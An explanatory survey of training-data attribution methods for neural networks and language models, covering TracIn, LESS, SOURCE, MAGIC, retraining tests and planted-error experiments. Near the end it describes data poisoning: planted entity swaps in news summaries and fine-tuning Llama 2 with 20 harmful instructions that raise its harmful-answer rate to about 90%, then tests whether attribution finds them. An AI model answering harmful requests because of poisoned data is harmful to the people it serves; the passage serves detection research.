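The checkpoint formula assumes that the run visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and it uses the parameters from the first checkpoint after each visit in place of those at the visit itself. The score therefore no longer depends on when the run reached the training example z. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement in one sense, because another run would visit the examples in a different order. The formula can also score an example that was never in the training set, by estimating the effect it would have had if the run had visited it at each checkpoint.

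The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from stretches where the loss falls steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very start and the gradients are tiny once it has levelled off. For the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint did. They also looked for mislabelled photographs by scoring each training image for its effect on its own loss. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the model learns different classes at different times.

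### Batches, momentum and Adam

The derivation assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic. With a batch of b examples, TracIn gives each example 1/b of its own dot product, which divides the credit only approximately. If A and B form a single batch at θ = 0, their shares are 5 and 7.5, which add up to 12.5, but the query loss falls by only 9.375. The difference comes from the square of their combined step, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

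Momentum causes a different error in TracIn. An optimiser with momentum updates the parameters using a running average of past gradients, so an example keeps affecting the parameter updates for many steps after its batch. TracIn counts only the example's effect at the step where it appears.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also divides each parameter's movement by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Accounting for this division can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose recent gradients have a typical size of 100 for parameter a and 1 for parameter b. The query's gradient is (1, 1) and the training example's is (10, −1). The plain dot product is 9, which makes the example a proponent. After Adam's division, the example's gradient becomes (0.1, −1) and the dot product is −0.9, which makes the example an opponent.

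### The cosine score in LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to Adam in order to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task. Their score for a candidate example z is

score(z, q) = sum over the epochs i of ηᵢ cos(∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

where Γ is the direction in which Adam would move the parameters if z came next, and ηᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i (an epoch is one pass through the data). Averaging the rate keeps an example from scoring highly just because it would come up early in the epoch, when the learning rate is higher.

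Γ depends on Adam's running averages, which depend on the data the model has already seen, but the method is supposed to choose that data. To get these averages before choosing the data, Xia and colleagues do a short warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the candidates. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. At the usual settings, the running average of past gradients makes up most of Adam's next update, so Γ mixes z's contribution with a part that is the same for every candidate.

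Xia and colleagues replaced the dot product with the cosine because the dot product strongly favoured short answers. They average the loss over an answer's tokens, so the gradient is also an average. In a long answer, the token gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, which makes their average short. If the token gradients were independent noise, the average over 100 tokens would be about a tenth as long as a single token's gradient. Xia and colleagues doubt that they are independent, since the tokens of one text are related, but they found that gradient length falls steeply as answers get longer. If the loss were summed over tokens, as in the definition used so far, the dot product would normally favour long answers.

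When Xia and colleagues selected data for a set of reasoning tasks, the chosen examples had an average length of 19 with the dot product and 101 with the cosine, against 105 for a random selection. For a multiple-choice exam, the average rose only from 11 to 15, so dividing by the gradients' length does not always select long examples. It also discards the size of the effect, as TrackStar does. Xia and colleagues think the real remedy would be to select individual tokens, because only some tokens in an answer help with the target task, but this took too much computation.

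Correcting for Adam improved results only slightly. Averaged over three benchmarks, models scored 50.5 when fine-tuned on data selected using Adam's direction, 49.7 with the plain gradient and 46.0 with random data. *LESS* selects future training data, which is easier than explaining a finished model. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses *LESS* scores only as a measure of similarity between queries and candidates.

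### What later steps do to an earlier effect

A has a higher TracIn score than B, but removing A raises the query loss by 1.5, while removing B raises it by 4. The scores correctly reflect that the loss fell further during A's step. They don't account for how B's step would have changed without A's: it would have been larger and made up half of the lost movement. Xia and colleagues make the general point that TracIn can be used to answer counterfactual questions about one step at a time, but not about training as a whole.

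To answer the larger question, we have to follow a small change through every later step. In the example, the second step computes θ₂ = 0.5 θ₁ + 3, so it halves any change in θ₁. More generally, a gradient step multiplies a small change in the parameters by (I − ηH), where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. If z appears alone at step k and has a small extra weight ε, the final parameters change by

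−ε ηₖ (I − η_last H_last) ⋯ (I − ηₖ₊₁ Hₖ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₖ)

Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. It accounts for the order of the data, the learning rate and when training stopped, and it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum of the loss. But it needs the parameters at every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model on which anyone had done the exact calculation by early 2024 had 300,000 parameters. A 2021 method called Hydra sets all the Hessians to zero, which removes the long product. In the two-step run, Hydra would give A and B equal scores because it ignores the halving.

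### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, keeps the long product but simplifies it. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average curvature and the average gradient on each example as constant within a segment. It estimates these averages from saved checkpoints, six in their experiments, and approximates the curvature with EK-FAC.

Consider a segment of K steps at learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ. Adding up the effects of all the steps multiplies the example's gradient by

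(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

and each later segment multiplies the result by its own exp(−ηKσ), the fraction of an earlier change that survives it. The table gives both factors for ηK = 10, for instance 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature σ | Undamped influence function, 1/σ | SOURCE, one segment | Influence function with damping of 0.1 | Fraction surviving another such segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
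| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 | 0.90 |

The third and fourth columns are close, so an influence function with damping 1/(ηK) is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. Damping can therefore be interpreted as accounting for limited training time, since a short run at a low learning rate doesn't move far in the flat directions.

The last column shows what happens to the effect of an example from an early stage of training. The effect disappears almost completely in sharply curved directions, because later training moves the parameters along those directions to wherever the later data puts them. Most of the effect survives in flat directions. To score a pretraining example after fine-tuning, SOURCE multiplies the first segment's factor by the second segment's surviving fraction, which an ordinary influence function cannot do.

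SOURCE needs roughly the compute of an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. A variant that first averages the parameters within each segment needs less, and its compute grows with the number of segments instead. SOURCE treats the gradients and curvature at different steps as statistically independent, although neighbouring steps have almost the same parameters. It also needs a curvature estimate without negative values, because with σ = −1 in the table, the surviving "fraction" would be about 22,000. SOURCE estimates the average effect of z over different random orders of the data, so it can be computed without knowing when z appeared in the actual run.

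### MAGIC's reverse pass

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through every training step without any of these approximations. It gives each training example a weight, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is removed, and differentiates the final query loss with respect to these weights. The result is a metagradient, a derivative of the finished model's behaviour with respect to a choice made before training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) also computes metagradients for other such choices, including the learning rate at each step and the pixels of deliberately harmful training images.

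The calculation runs backwards from the end of training. It tracks one quantity, D, the derivative of the final query loss with respect to the parameters at the current point in the run. For the two-step run, it goes as follows.

1. At the end, θ₂ = 4 and the query's target is 5, so D = 4 − 5 = −1.
2. With a weight w on B, the second step is θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.5w(θ₁ − 6). At θ₁ = 2, θ₂ rises by 2 per unit of w, so B's score is −1 × 2 = −2.
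3. To move D back past the second step, multiply it by the 0.5 by which that step shrinks any change in θ₁. Now D = −0.5.
4. With a weight w on A, the first step is θ₁ = 0 − 0.5w(0 − 4) = 2w, so A's score is −0.5 × 2 = −1.

An example that appears in several steps gets the sum of its contributions. Both examples are proponents: their scores are negative because giving either one more weight lowers the query loss. Removing an example reduces its weight by 1, so the predicted change in loss has the opposite sign from the score. The table compares these predictions with those of the other methods.

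| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function at the final checkpoint | 0 | 1 |
| TracIn, step by step | 10 | 6 |
| MAGIC's predicted rise in query loss on removal | 1 | 2 |
| Actual rise on removal | 1.5 | 4 |

MAGIC works backwards through the training run because a single reverse pass scores every training example for a given query, whereas a forward calculation would have to follow each example separately.

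### Storage, compute and smoothness

The reverse pass needs the training state from every step, starting with the last. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter, which are its value and two running averages. For GPT-2 small, one state takes about 1.5 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, so storing the states for 1,024 steps would take about 1.5 terabytes.

REPLAY, Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, saves only some of the states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training. Training must be deterministic so that rerunning it produces the same states. REPLAY divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then repeats the process within each segment, starting with the last. For T steps, it stores about k log_k T states and does the equivalent of 1 + log_k T training runs. With T = 1,024 and k = 32, that is about 64 states, or 95 gigabytes,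 and three training runs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library with the first public versions of both MAGIC and SOURCE, offers an alternative in which compute grows only in proportion to T and storage grows with the square root of T.

Each backward step also has to differentiate a gradient calculation. This takes two to three times as many operations as the gradient itself, and the highly optimised software for ordinary training doesn't support it. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total at three to five times the compute of training for each query. For one query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods can reuse most of their work for further queries and MAGIC cannot, so 500 queries would need as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

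Quirke and colleagues point out that many developers release only the final parameters of their models. For these models, outsiders can apply MAGIC and SOURCE only to fine-tuning runs they carry out themselves.

A derivative is useful only if the final model responds smoothly to small changes in the weights on the training examples, and with standard training it often doesn't. Engstrom and colleagues found that these derivatives, called metagradients, were often infinite and generally unhelpful for ordinary training runs. To test a training recipe, they run it three times: with no change to the data, with a small change, and with twice that change. If the recipe is smooth, the second half of the change moves most parameters in the same direction as the first. They made an image classifier's training smoother by widening the network, normalising activations before the nonlinear function instead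 of after it, and scaling down the final outputs. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those first steps. Another problem is that D passes through every step without rescaling, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that it overflows over a full run. If each step enlarged D by 10%, a thousand steps would multiply it by more than 10⁴¹, beyond the range of standard 32-bit numbers.

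### Many queries at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the computation needed for large sets of queries. The reverse pass is linear in its starting value, so if D starts as a weighted sum of several queries' gradients, the pass returns the same weighted sum of their scores. A few well-chosen sums may therefore be enough to estimate the scores for every query.

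Suppose there are two training examples, and their true scores are (1, 2) for one query and (2, 4) for another. A single pass on the sum of the queries returns (3, 6). Each query's scores are a multiple of (3, 6), so we can recover them exactly if we know the multiples. If the second query's scores were (2, −1) instead, the pass would return (3, 1). The multiple of (3, 1) closest to the first query's scores is (1.5, 0.5), which ranks the two examples in the wrong order.

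To find the multiples, Chen and colleagues follow each reverse pass with a forward pass. They adjust all the example weights in proportion to the scores just measured, calculate how the final parameters would change, and take the dot product of that change with each query's gradient.

MAGE and SPELL are two rules for choosing the sums. MAGE is meant to minimize the total squared error, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. SPELL is meant to give every query equal importance. The difference is large in practice. On the image classifier, the quarter of queries with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. When the test removed 1% of the data, SPELL with 100 reverse passes for 500 queries had an LDS of 0.45 on that classifier and 0.55 on a 92-million-parameter language model. Exact scores from 500 passes reached 0.91 and 0.995, so using a fifth of the passes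 lost about half of the LDS.

### What "exact" means

MAGIC gives the exact first derivative at the point where every example has a weight of 1, so for small changes in weight its predictions are close to the actual effect. If we reduce A's weight from 1 to 0.9 in the two-step run, the predicted rise in query loss is 0.1 and the actual rise is 0.105. If we remove A entirely, the predicted rise is 1 and the actual rise is 1.5, and if we remove both examples, the predicted rise is 3 and the actual rise is 12. Ilyas and Engstrom also find that predictions for real models get worse as they remove more of the data.

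The derivative also applies only to one run, with a fixed starting point and order of examples. If B comes before A, A's score changes from −1 to −0.75 and B's from −2 to −2.25. "Removing" an example here means giving it a weight of zero while keeping its place in the batch, whereas deleting it from the file could shift every later example into a different batch.

Ilyas and Engstrom call this narrower target single-model attribution, and they defend it on the grounds that people often want to know about a particular model. To learn how a training procedure behaves on average, they suggest averaging the scores over several random seeds, each of which needs its own training run and reverse pass.

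The single-run question is the natural one for the summariser that wrote "China", but removing the altered summaries together may change the query's loss too much for a first derivative to predict. Nearly all of them push that loss in the same direction, so removing them could change it far more than removing the same number of random examples would.

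## Retraining tests: do the scores predict what happens when data is removed?

The most direct test of an attribution method is to remove some training data, retrain the model and check whether the query loss changes as the scores predicted. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model up to a few hundred times, each time leaving out a different random subset, often 1% of the data, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual query losses.

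Because the researchers change only the data, a high correlation is good evidence that the scores reflect causes. But that evidence applies only to the model, training method and kind of removal they tested. Nobody will pretrain a large language model hundreds of times for this purpose, so any claim about such models has to extrapolate from smaller ones.

### Early tests and the dispute about them

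In the first tests, Koh and Liang's influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining an image network of about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi then tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). Both studies removed one example at a time and continued training from the trained parameters.

Their smallest networks classified 150 iris flowers by species, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in the deeper networks, so a straight-line estimate would hold over a smaller region.

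The table gives their rank correlations for image networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest.

| Network | Digits, test image with the highest loss | Digits, test image with median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
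| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removed examples, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large for that. Correlations also varied widely with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 on the small convolutional network.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but Basu and colleagues doubted their own measurements. When they continued training for the same two epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by nearly that much, so the "actual" effects they measured probably came mostly from the extra training.

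Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They note that the earlier paper reported no significance tests. However, they scored and retrained only the last layer, which on its own is a linear classifier, so their result is weak evidence about what happens when all the parameters are retrained.

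They also criticised the test. In two of their experiments, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes was about 0.85, but the estimates were close to the actual changes in one and far off in the other. When they continued training a digit classifier, its test loss fluctuated, which suggests that the classifier had left the minimum where the influence estimate applied. But their larger networks still did poorly on the test. They conclude only that the tests are flawed, which doesn't show that the influence scores are right.

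Bae and colleagues gave the other main reply, that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of adjusting the finished model, which is different from the effect of retraining it. Their findings also conflict with those of Basu and colleagues, who found that continuing from the trained parameters gave much the same results as retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues found that the difference between these two procedures was one of the largest contributors to the gap between influence estimates and retraining results.

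### How noisy is the target?

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked whether the actual effect of removing an example is stable enough to predict. They trained small image classifiers ten times with each example and ten times without it, and kept five checkpoints from each run. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average change in loss was large relative to the variation between models. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true average effect were zero.

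When each run started from different parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 with 150 handwritten digits as training data and 0.69 with 500 photographs. So for a typical pair, you couldn't detect any effect of the training image even through real retraining, although one image out of 150 should matter far more than one out of a million. Most of the noise came from the starting parameters. When these stayed fixed and only the order of the data varied, the average for digits fell to 0.025, but it rose to 0.37 with one more layer and to 0.79 with a transformer.

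An attribution score can be much more stable than the effect it is supposed to estimate. For the digits, the average p-value was 0.003 for the cosine between gradients and 0.33 for retraining. A method that gives the same answer for every seed may therefore understate how uncertain the effect is.

Noise may not be the only problem. On the digits, Nguyen and colleagues found that none of the gradient methods' average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining, though ten runs may be too few to average out the noise. The scores did correlate with the effect of taking one more training step on the example, a much more local change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect clearly exceeds the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

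*Distributional Training Data Attribution* is more optimistic, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". It treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, so a method's task is to predict how removing data would shift that distribution. On small networks, common methods were good at predicting the shift from removing a single example, once the researchers had trained enough models to measure it.

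Measuring the effect of removing a single example can take a very large number of training runs. Suppose that removing an example changes the average query loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs. To measure this with a standard error of half the effect, we would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without. Removing many examples at once makes the effect much easier to measure. If 10,000 examples have unrelated effects of this size, the sum of their effects varies from subset to subset about 100 times as much as a single effect would, so it is about as large as the noise between runs.

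Noise from the random seed limits how well any method's predictions can correlate with the retraining results. If the data and the seed contribute equally to the variation in the results, a method that predicts the average effect perfectly will have a correlation of 0.71 with single retrainings. If the seed's contribution has three times the standard deviation of the data's, the limit is 0.32. Averaging nine retrainings per subset, each with a different seed, would raise it back to 0.71.

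A simple way to estimate this limit is to retrain on every subset twice, with different seeds, and correlate the two sets of results. The limit is roughly the square root of that correlation. An LDS of 0.3 is therefore about as good as a method can get if the two sets correlate at 0.1, but poor if they correlate at 0.9. Without this check, a low LDS could reflect either a poor method or variation between seeds.

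Averages can also miss part of an example's effect. In a small regression problem in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. On handwritten digits, the paper's method identified examples whose removal would reduce this variation, and retraining confirmed the reduction. Finding these examples would not improve a method's LDS, which ranks subsets by their average effect. The paper therefore proposes versions of LDS that compare other features of the distribution of predictions across runs.

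### Comparing methods with the randomness held fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by using the same starting parameters and data order in every retraining. Only the removed data can then change the result, so a method could in principle predict it perfectly. They tested MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, by removing 1% of a small image classifier's training data. It had an LDS of 0.96, while the existing methods they tried reached about 0.25. On a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, whereas predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

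In June 2026, Quirke and colleagues published a broader comparison using their own implementations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared each method's predictions for 50 test passages with the results from 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
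| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC predicts the retrained models' results almost perfectly from which data was removed, so random variation among those models can't explain the other three methods' lower scores.

Part of the shortfall may arise because an example's effect depends on the order of the training data. SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over different orders, and the influence functions behind EK-FAC and TrackStar ignore the order altogether. If the effects in one run correlate at 0.25 with those in another, a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate at only 0.5 with either run. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model may well agree better than that, in which case most of the shortfall is the methods' own error. Comparing the same scores with results averaged over many data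 orders would help to settle this.

There are also reasons to expect real error. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves that, under certain conditions, the derivative through the training run converges to the influence function as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a small regression experiment, the two correlated at about 0.9 late in training. A short fine-tuning run is far from that limit, and EK-FAC also approximates the curvature.

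LDS puts TrackStar at a particular disadvantage because it adds up the scores as if they were effect sizes, and TrackStar's scores are cosines. Quirke and colleagues attribute TrackStar's result to compressing the gradients, which they didn't do for EK-FAC. Either way, a low LDS doesn't show that TrackStar is bad at finding relevant documents, which is what Chang and colleagues designed it to do.

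Quirke and colleagues also tried a retraining test that takes less compute, on a larger model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly of biology-related text, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to a set of biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This shows that the highest-scoring tokens matter for performance on those questions, but it doesn't test the rest of the ranking.

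### Learning rates, optimisers and long runs

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the sources of error in methods that follow the training run. They measured how the final loss changes when an example is left out of a single training step and everything else in the run stays the same, which is a narrower target than the usual leave-one-out effect. This setup removes nearly all the random variation, so if a method scores poorly, the method itself is probably the cause.

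Many of these methods assume plain gradient descent even for models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. This mismatch caused the largest avoidable error. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the method that accounts for AdamW's running averages and its rescaling of each parameter. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

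| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

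Matching the optimiser used in training improves the scores in every setting, but they are still poor at high learning rates. Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line estimate of how the parameters move. Each step adds a small error, which grows with the learning rate, and these errors build up over the remaining steps. In the experiments on digits, the corrected method ranked examples from the last few batches almost perfectly but did much worse on examples from early in training.

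Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC. It differentiates through the real optimiser, so the mismatch doesn't apply, but it is also a first-order method and should have the same build-up on long runs. Deng and colleagues also found a formula that estimates the error for each example without any retraining. On small digit classifiers, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so it might be possible to flag the least reliable scores.

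### Following a model as it learns arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* tests MAGIC on models that learn a skill from scratch. The researchers trained models of 86 million and 152 million parameters, the larger one on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, which they call families:

- worked examples, which state a problem and then solve it step by step
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
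- verbal procedures, which describe the same kind of calculation in sentences
- code traces, which write it as a short program

The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test consisted of 200 add-then-multiply problems. The larger model solved all 200 and the smaller one 189, while models trained without arithmetic solved none. The researchers divided the training data into blocks of 512 tokens and scored each block by its effect on the loss for held-out answers.

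Scoring the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps failed. The derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. The researchers clipped the derivative, scaling it down whenever it grew too large. This made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With just 12 retrained models per seed, these figures are compatible with no correlation or a moderate one, but not with the near-perfect LDS that MAGIC achieves on short runs.

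Clipping also changes the calculation by reducing the weight of earlier steps relative to later ones, so the experiment doesn't prove that an exact derivative through the full run would fail. It probably would, though. If the straight-line estimate multiplies a tiny change by 10⁵⁰ while the real loss stays within ordinary bounds, the estimate can only be accurate for changes far smaller than removing a block of text.

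The scores predicted the effects of removing data much better over short windows of training. The researchers took a saved checkpoint of the larger model, trained it for another 100 steps on new data and scored only the blocks used in those steps. For each window, they retrained 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the blocks each time.

| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
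|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

As a baseline, they also scored blocks with a plain dot product at the starting checkpoint. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21 on the six windows where they tried it. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so judging the method by its top results would have been misleading.

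The scores predicted poorly over longer windows. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. This fits the build-up of error that Deng and colleagues describe. Results were also poor with smaller batches, but those runs had more steps, so either difference could be the cause.

The effects inside a window are also small. Across the four windows, removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss by 0.08% to 1.1%, and the number of test problems solved hardly changed during a window. The scores therefore explain slight improvements in the loss at different stages, but not why the model learned to add and then multiply.

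Scores that work within one run are almost useless for other runs. When the researchers scored the same blocks in runs that differed only in batch size, optimiser or damping, the rankings correlated at between −0.01 and 0.09. Between seeds of the smaller model, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. At a correlation of 0.08, even a perfect estimate of a block's average effect would correlate at only about 0.28 with its effect in any one run, so a method designed to estimate the average would do badly in this setting however accurate it was.

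The pattern across families was more stable. When the skill first appeared, worked examples and primitive facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%. Web text was rare in both groups. Other runs and the smaller model showed broadly the same pattern. It shows which kinds of text move the loss most, but not whether they help on balance, because each family's average score was close to zero and changed sign between windows.

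### Removing whole groups

To find out which families the model needed, the researchers deleted them, removing 3,200 of 25,600 blocks. They then trained on the rest for eight epochs from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, with three seeds for each deletion.

| Removed blocks | Test problems solved (average, of 200) | Difference from random removal |
|---|---|---|
| All worked examples | 0 | −148 |
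| All primitive facts | 126 | −22 |
| All code traces | 139 | −9 |
| All verbal procedures | 143.7 | −4.3 |
| A quarter of the web text | 163 | +15 |
| Random blocks | 148 | – |

The retraining results rank the four arithmetic families in the same order as their over-representation among the most helpful blocks. This is encouraging, but it would happen by chance one time in 24. The comparison with random removal is also not quite fair, because deleting an arithmetic family lowers arithmetic's share of the remaining data from 50% to 42.9%, and deleting web text raises it to 57.1%. These shifts could account for the smaller differences.

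The effect of removing worked examples is too large to explain this way. They are the only family written in the format of the test, so without them the model may never learn how to lay out an answer, even if it can do the sums. Primitive facts don't share that format, yet removing them also lowered the score. In the smaller model, removing worked examples again reduced the score to zero, but the drop from removing primitive facts was not statistically significant.

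Worked examples had average scores near zero, but the skill disappeared without them. One reason is that the scores cover 100 steps, while the deletion covers eight epochs. The other is that scores for single blocks can't simply be added up to predict the effect of removing a whole group. Quirke and colleagues state that the methods in their library assume scores can be added this way.

Adding up the effects of removing single examples can underestimate the effect of removing them together. Suppose nine training examples teach the same fact, and the query loss with k of them is 10/(1 + k). With all nine, the loss is 1. Removing any one raises it by only about 0.11, because the other eight still teach the fact, so adding the nine effects predicts a rise of 1. But removing all nine raises the loss to 10, a rise of 9.

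MAGIC has a milder version of the same problem. Its LDS falls as Ilyas and Engstrom increase the share of data removed at random from 1% to 20%.

Random removals are also an easy test, because they rarely take out much of any one group. In the England–China case, a random 1% of the training set would contain about 24 of the 2,383 altered summaries, usually give or take about five. An LDS of 0.98 would show that the scores predict the effect of differences of that size, but we want to know what happens if all 2,383 are removed together.

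## Planted-error experiments: comparing a wrong output with a corrected one

A planted-error experiment tests whether attribution scores can find all the examples that together cause a mistake. Researchers put known errors into the training data, train a model that repeats them, and check whether a method ranks the planted examples above the rest. The experiment takes one training run instead of hundreds, and it is similar to cleaning a data set, where the goal is a list of examples to delete.

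The England–China swap is one of four that Ladhak and colleagues planted in XSum, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. The others replaced Wales with Scotland, Australia with France, and London with Belfast. For each pair, they found the training examples with the first name in both the article and the summary, and half the time they replaced it with the second name in the summary. For example, they changed "England" to "China" in a summary that began "England have reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup", though the article was about England's match against Norway.

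A summariser trained on the original data would not make these substitutions, so the altered summaries must be responsible as a group. The experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. If 500 of the 2,383 altered England summaries had produced nearly all of the effect, a method that ranked only those 500 at the top would still get a low score for missing the others.

### Plain scores often miss planted errors

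Ladhak and colleagues trained BART-base, a fairly small text-to-text model, on the altered data. For each swap, they used five of the model's wrong summaries as queries. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. BARTScore compares texts by a model's internal representations of them.

| Method | England → China | Wales → Scotland | Australia → France | London → Belfast | Mean |
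|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BM25 | 31.65 | 7.70 | 9.60 | 2.70 | 12.91 |
| BARTScore | 8.96 | 1.25 | 2.07 | 3.39 | 3.91 |
| TracIn | 5.70 | 2.66 | 2.44 | 2.05 | 3.21 |

TracIn ranked a randomly chosen planted example above a randomly chosen clean one 69% to 75% of the time (the area under the ROC curve), compared with 50% by chance. But planted examples are so rare that this modest advantage is of little use. If the top tenth of the England–China ranking contained three tenths of the planted examples, only 3.5% of the examples in that top tenth would be planted.

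Li, Zhao and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama 2 and Mistral, two open 7-billion-parameter models, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on a mixture of harmless instructions and 20 harmful ones. Even with 230 harmless examples in the mixture, the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. They then used harmful answers as queries and measured how often the top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful ones. The table gives these percentages for Llama 2. DataInf is an approximate influence function for models trained with LoRA, and representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on two texts without using gradients.

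| Harmful share of the data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

With 20 harmful examples among 250, picking at random would succeed 8% of the time, so the dot product and LiSSA did far worse than chance. They must have ranked some harmless examples first for nearly every query. For a request about insider trading, both methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Unusually long gradients could produce this pattern, and Li and colleagues did not try dividing by gradient length.

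Representation similarity also did worse further down the ranking. On Mistral, with the same 250 examples, only about three of its top 20 were harmful.

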